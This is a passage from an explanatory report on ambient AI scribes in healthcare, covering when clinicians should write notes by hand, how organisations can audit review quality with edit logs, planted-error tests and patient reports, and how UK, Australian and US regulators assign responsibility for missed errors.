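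Full review would probably find more errors than the directed checks if clinicians had time to do it properly, but it wouldn't find them all. In the *CARE* study, clinicians without flags spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each document with the source in front of them and found only half of the omissions. Individual results ranged from 20% to 70%.

Few clinics can add hours of checking to each doctor's day. If a policy requires it anyway, doctors will have to skim, and each will choose what to skip. A directed review procedure at least specifies in writing, in advance, what to skip. Full review against the source is still worth the time for a long hospital stay, or when directed checks find several errors in a draft.

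### When to write the document by hand

Some documents take longer to review than to write. If the directed checks and full read take three minutes, a clinician who could type the note in two should type it. This probably applies to notes on many short follow-up calls.

AI drafting also works badly when the most important part of the document was never said aloud. Satheakeerthy, Jesudason and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, gave Llama 3.3 unfinished notes from 20 eye clinic patients and asked it to suggest the plan. They judged six of the plans unsafe. For one patient, the doctor had planned to remove a tube in the operating theatre, but the model suggested a return visit in six months. The model had to guess the doctor's plan, and a scribe may do the same if the doctor doesn't state it. A clinician who prefers not to explain their reasoning in front of the patient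 can write the assessment and plan themselves and let the software draft the history.

Satheakeerthy and colleagues argue from experience with programming assistants that AI drafting is safe when errors are easy to identify and their effects are easy to contain. A wrong word in a history of knee pain may meet both conditions. An error in a schedule for reducing steroids is hard to identify because several doses could look plausible, and hard to contain because the patient may follow the wrong one for weeks.

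O'Kane and colleagues recommend typing when a room remains too noisy, and deciding in advance which conversations not to record, such as a disclosure of abuse. Clinicians should also type the note when they won't have a usable source to check a draft against at review. If the product deletes its recordings and the clinician can't check the draft until the evening, a few lines typed straight after the visit are likely to be more reliable than a full-page draft that nobody can verify.

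## How to tell whether review still works in daily use

The signature that completes a review is often the only record of it, and it shows only who approved the text and when. A doctor who checked every dose against the conversation leaves the same entry as one who clicked "sign" without scrolling down, so even a full set of signatures doesn't show what share of errors reviewers catch.

Electronic records can also log how much of a draft the clinician changed and how long it was open. These data are easy to collect, but they don't show how many errors remain. To find that out, an organisation can compare signed documents with their sources, test reviewers on drafts with known errors, and collect reports from the people who read the documents later.

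### What edits and time on screen can show

In the Davis pilot, the scribe's vendor counted the words that physicians added, replaced or deleted. Taylor and colleagues report that physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in the 960 notes with usable data. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, and physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited.

A physician may leave a note unedited because it is correct or because they didn't read it. The Davis physicians found no fault in 68% of the drafts they rated, so all 143 unedited notes could have been good drafts that someone read and approved. But if physicians left notes unedited regardless of quality, about eight of the 143 would have contained a serious error, given the 5.3% rate they reported. The researchers didn't compare edits with ratings note by note, so we can't tell which explanation is closer.

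A doctor may edit a note heavily without checking it properly. Correcting ramipril 10 mg to 5 mg changes one word, or 0.4% of a 250-word note. A doctor who dislikes the scribe's style can rewrite a third of the note and leave the wrong dose in it. The ear, nose and throat specialists at Davis changed a median of 34.4% of the words in 21 notes, about four times as much as the family doctors (8.3%), yet gave top marks to at least three-quarters of the drafts they rated.

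A fall in corrections is just as hard to interpret. In this invented example, clinicians make half as many corrections after six months, for one of two reasons:

| | Errors per draft | Catch rate | Corrections per note | Errors left per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Later, with better drafts | 0.25 | 60% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Later, with less careful review | 0.50 | 30% | 0.15 | 0.35 |

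The log would contain the same number of corrections for the last two rows, although one row has three and a half times as many remaining errors as the other.

In the Hawaii pilot described in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians reported that 104 of 494 notes (21.1%) needed no edits. Frequent users' time on notes fell from 7.14 to 5.63 minutes per appointment, while their average note grew by 7% to 6,121 characters. A note that long is roughly 1,000 words and takes about four minutes to read, which left little time to compare it with anything else. Some of the text may have come straight from the record, though, and needed less attention.

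The Davis researchers pooled two months of data and the Hawaii researchers pooled three, so neither study shows whether clinicians edited less as they got used to the scribe. Nobody seems to have published figures on this, so an organisation should keep its own from the first week. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking both heavily edited and unedited notes to detect changes in vigilance early. If one doctor's share of unedited notes rises from 10% to 50% while colleagues with the same scribe and similar patients stay at 10%, someone should audit a few of that doctor's notes.

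Time on screen can show that a note wasn't reviewed properly, but not that it was. Nobody can read a 250-word note in five seconds, but a note that was open for ten minutes may have been behind another window for nine of them. If managers set targets for time on screen or number of edits, clinicians can meet them by leaving notes open or changing a few words.

### Audits of signed documents

Auditors repeat the baseline count by listing the errors in each saved draft, then check which remain in the signed document. If 100 drafts contained 40 errors and 24 remain after signing, clinicians caught 16, or 40%, with a 95% interval of 26% to 55%. Auditors should also count errors that clinicians introduced while editing.

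Replaying ten randomly chosen 15-minute visits each month would take an auditor two and a half hours a month and cover 120 notes a year. Auditors can also check extra notes that went unedited, which may reveal problems sooner, but they should count these separately because they aren't a random sample.

Auditors need the source recording or transcript to still exist when they check a record. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, warns that some tools may not store recordings and transcripts, which limits independent checks. The vendor in the Hawaii pilot deleted both after 30 days, so a quarterly audit there would have found most of its sources gone. Sampling records monthly, with permission to keep the sampled recordings longer, avoids this problem.

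Auditors also need to apply the same standard every time. In the experiment by Fox and colleagues, a new instruction alone increased the error count more than eightfold. If auditors re-mark ten notes from the first audit in each later round, they can check whether they have become stricter or more lenient.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. They will have to schedule time for this. At Davis, each physician agreed to rate 20 drafts, but the median physician rated 11, even though entering a rating took a median of 38 seconds and physicians were reminded regularly.

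### Planted errors in training copies

A planted-error test measures reviewers' catch rate without anyone having to search for unknown errors. The organisation takes realistic drafts with their sources, inserts known errors into some, and asks clinicians to review them all as they normally would. The drafts must be training copies kept outside the live record, because a missed error in the live record could reach a patient.

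Suppose a doctor corrects 12 of 20 planted errors. The catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 78%, which is too wide to rank doctors or to justify reprimanding one. If ten doctors review 20 errors each and catch 120 of the 200, the interval for the group's catch rate narrows to about 53% to 67%, or somewhat wider because doctors differ.

The total can also hide a weakness with particular types of error. A doctor who caught all five wrong outputs, four of five additions, two of five pieces of misplaced text and one of five omissions would also score 12 out of 20. Catching only one omission in five is a reason to test the doctor on more omissions, but the estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 4% to 62%.

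Most of the drafts should be free of planted errors, or reviewers will expect one every time. If one draft in five has a planted error, close to the proportion in the patient-message experiment, a round with 100 errors needs 500 drafts. Ten doctors sharing the drafts would each spend two and a half hours on them, at three minutes per draft. That round would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40%. With only 20 errors per round, the practice would usually miss a fall that large.

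Like the patient-message experiment, a test can overstate or understate the share of errors doctors catch in daily work, so it is better for comparing one round with the next than for estimating how many errors get through in the clinic. Half the doctors can review one set of drafts and half another, then swap sets in the next round, so that a harder set isn't mistaken for a fall in vigilance.

### Reports from patients and later clinicians

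Patients can find errors that the signing clinician has no reason to suspect. For example, the woman in the invented telephone call about a cough knows that she coughed up blood, so she could spot the error if she read her note.

Patients have caught errors after clinicians missed them. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, began work on *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) after people told its local branches about mistakes in their records. It collected 44 stories and commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026. One contributor, a health professional, found a wrong diagnosis in their own summary. The service eventually corrected it but described it as a typo. Another, who has a communication disability, didn't recognize the AI-written notes as what they had meant to say.

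*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes more of the watchdog's cases. In one, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a particular kind of nerve damage, but the scribe dropped "null", leaving the patient with a report of the disease. Another summary said a doctor had told the patient to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. A third left out a consultant's instruction to ask for a repeat prescription of migraine medication.

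These stories don't give an error rate, since people with a complaint are more likely to write in. Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether scribes make records more or less accurate than clinicians' own notes, and one contributor had found an AI-assisted letter more accurate than earlier ones. Patients also found mistakes before scribes became common. Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records* covers an earlier survey for the watchdog, in which the mistakes included missing diagnoses and medications. An organisation that wants to learn about its scribe from complaints should therefore record, for each complaint, whether software drafted the document.

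Patients often can't provide that detail. Of the 2,795 people in the poll who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% weren't aware of a scribe, either because the clinician didn't use one or because nobody mentioned it. Healthwatch England recommends telling patients about scribes when they book and giving them a contact for errors in their records. In its poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the output.

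Clinicians who use the record later notice different problems, such as a discharge summary that stops a drug without giving a reason. They need an easy way to report these problems to the hospital, which needs to count the reports by document and type of error. The inspector general for the US veterans' health system, VA OIG, recommends building AI risks into existing patient safety programmes and training staff to recognize and report AI-related events. Using existing programmes seems better than creating a separate AI reporting system, because the person who finds a wrong dose may not know whether AI wrote it.

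Patients can report few errors even when there are many, because some never open their records, and those who do can't report a missing fact if they didn't know it was important. Their reports are most useful for finding kinds of error that nobody had thought to audit.

### When to tighten or relax review

The triggers below are suggested starting points. No study has tested them, and a small practice may need longer to collect the same numbers.

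| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The vendor updates the software, or the organisation changes a template | Rerun saved test consultations, and review more closely until an audit of new notes is complete |
| The scribe moves into a new setting, such as interpreted visits | Measure a separate baseline there |
| A serious error turns up in a signed document | Correct it, tell anyone who may have acted on it, and search similar documents for the same error |
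| The catch rate falls by 20 points in a round of about 100 planted errors | Look at workload and access to the source first, then add time or a second reviewer for high-risk documents |
| Audits of 300 documents find no serious errors of one kind in the drafts | Consider dropping the routine check for that kind, but keep it in the audits |

An organisation may not know when its AI scribe has been updated. Fox and colleagues couldn't obtain a version identifier from any of the three scribes they tested, so they could only record the date of each note. As a safeguard, an organisation can run the same simulated consultations through the product every month and count the errors in the new notes. If 30% of notes usually contain an error, a test of about 40 consultations would probably detect a jump to 60% but would usually miss a rise to 40%, so it doesn't replace the audit.

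Relaxing a check needs stronger evidence than adding one, because once clinicians stop looking for an error, only the audits and outside reports can show that it has returned. Even if 300 drafts contain no serious error of one kind, the true rate could still be 1%, so the ten-second identity check should stay however good the results are.

A fall in edits is not a reason to relax review, since it may mean that clinicians have already relaxed.

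### What regulators and health authorities ask for

UK regulation leaves most of this monitoring to the organisations that use scribes. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the UK medical device regulator, the MHRA, covers all three documents discussed here. Software that summarises a consultation, drafts a discharge summary from the record or fills in a medication list is not a medical device if it only organises existing information for a clinician to review. It becomes one if it suggests diagnoses or treatments, or if the manufacturer advertises that it guides diagnosis or treatment. Manufacturers have to reassess whether the product is a medical device every time they change it.

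A clinician reviews the draft in each exempt example, but the guidance doesn't require evidence that such reviews find errors. It leaves the safe use of exempt products to other bodies. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* points out that suppliers previously needed a basic device registration to join the NHS list of scribes.

NHS England's guidance advises organisations to ask suppliers about rates of errors and omissions, audit clinical documents continuously and review incident reports. In a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA make users responsible for validating output before anyone relies on it for care. They also tell boards to consider automation bias and to secure contract rights to monitor performance and manage changes, including AI model updates. Neither the guidance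 nor the letter sets a maximum error rate or a minimum catch rate.

Australia's regulator, the TGA, takes a similar view of which scribes are devices but is stricter about discharge summaries. In its example of an exempt tool, the software doesn't determine what is relevant in the patient's record. Any tool that condenses a 15-day stay into a page has to leave out most of the chart, so it probably couldn't meet that description. The TGA expects clinicians to verify what enters the record and to check regularly that the product still performs as expected and that updates haven't added new functions.

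Many Australian AI scribes may already count as medical devices. *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the TGA examined 12 scribes and found device functions in eight, none of them registered as a device. In The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns*, a TGA official also described a lack of monitoring controls and said that action could follow within 12 months.

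The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) advises clinicians who aren't satisfied with the evidence for a tool's accuracy to reconsider using it, in consultation with their organisation. This is sensible advice, but a clinician would struggle to follow it without local audit results.

US authorities are still asking how to monitor AI tools and limit their mistakes. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* introduces a discussion paper that covers monitoring after a product goes on sale. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and comments closed on October 19, 2026. In it, FDA asks how manufacturers should detect changes to models they buy from other companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).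 So a scribe's vendor may also have trouble knowing when its product has changed. The paper concerns medical devices and might not apply to scribes that only draft notes. GAO found few independent studies of these tools' accuracy and asks what information providers and policymakers would need to keep mistakes low.

### Who is responsible for a missed error

The British and Australian authorities make the clinician responsible for checking the draft, with good reason. The clinician who signs is the last person to see the draft before others rely on it and, for a visit note, is usually the only reviewer who was at the visit. They can also refuse to sign and write the note themselves. If no one person were responsible for a document, each person could assume that someone else had checked it.

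The signer controls only some of the factors that determine whether an error gets through. They can't see when the vendor changes the model, and they can't give the twenty-sixth note of the morning the same attention as the first. They may also have no recording to check and no say in how many patients they see. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* quotes critics of the MHRA's decision, who object that it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess.

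The person who signs a record may share the legal consequences with others. NHS England warns that there is little case law on AI and that an NHS organisation may be liable for a claim because it can't delegate its duty of care to patients. It recommends contracts that set out the supplier's responsibilities.

Holding each party responsible for what it can see and change would be fairer and probably safer. Vendors should announce updates and identify versions. Organisations should allow enough time for review, keep the sources available and measure how many errors reviewers catch. Clinicians should carry out the checks assigned to them and correct what they know to be wrong. A doctor who signs "chest clear" after a phone call can catch the error because he knows he didn't examine the chest. The GP whose software turned "mm-hm" into "uh-uh" didn't have what he needed to catch the mistake,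 and disciplining him would make colleagues less willing to report similar errors.
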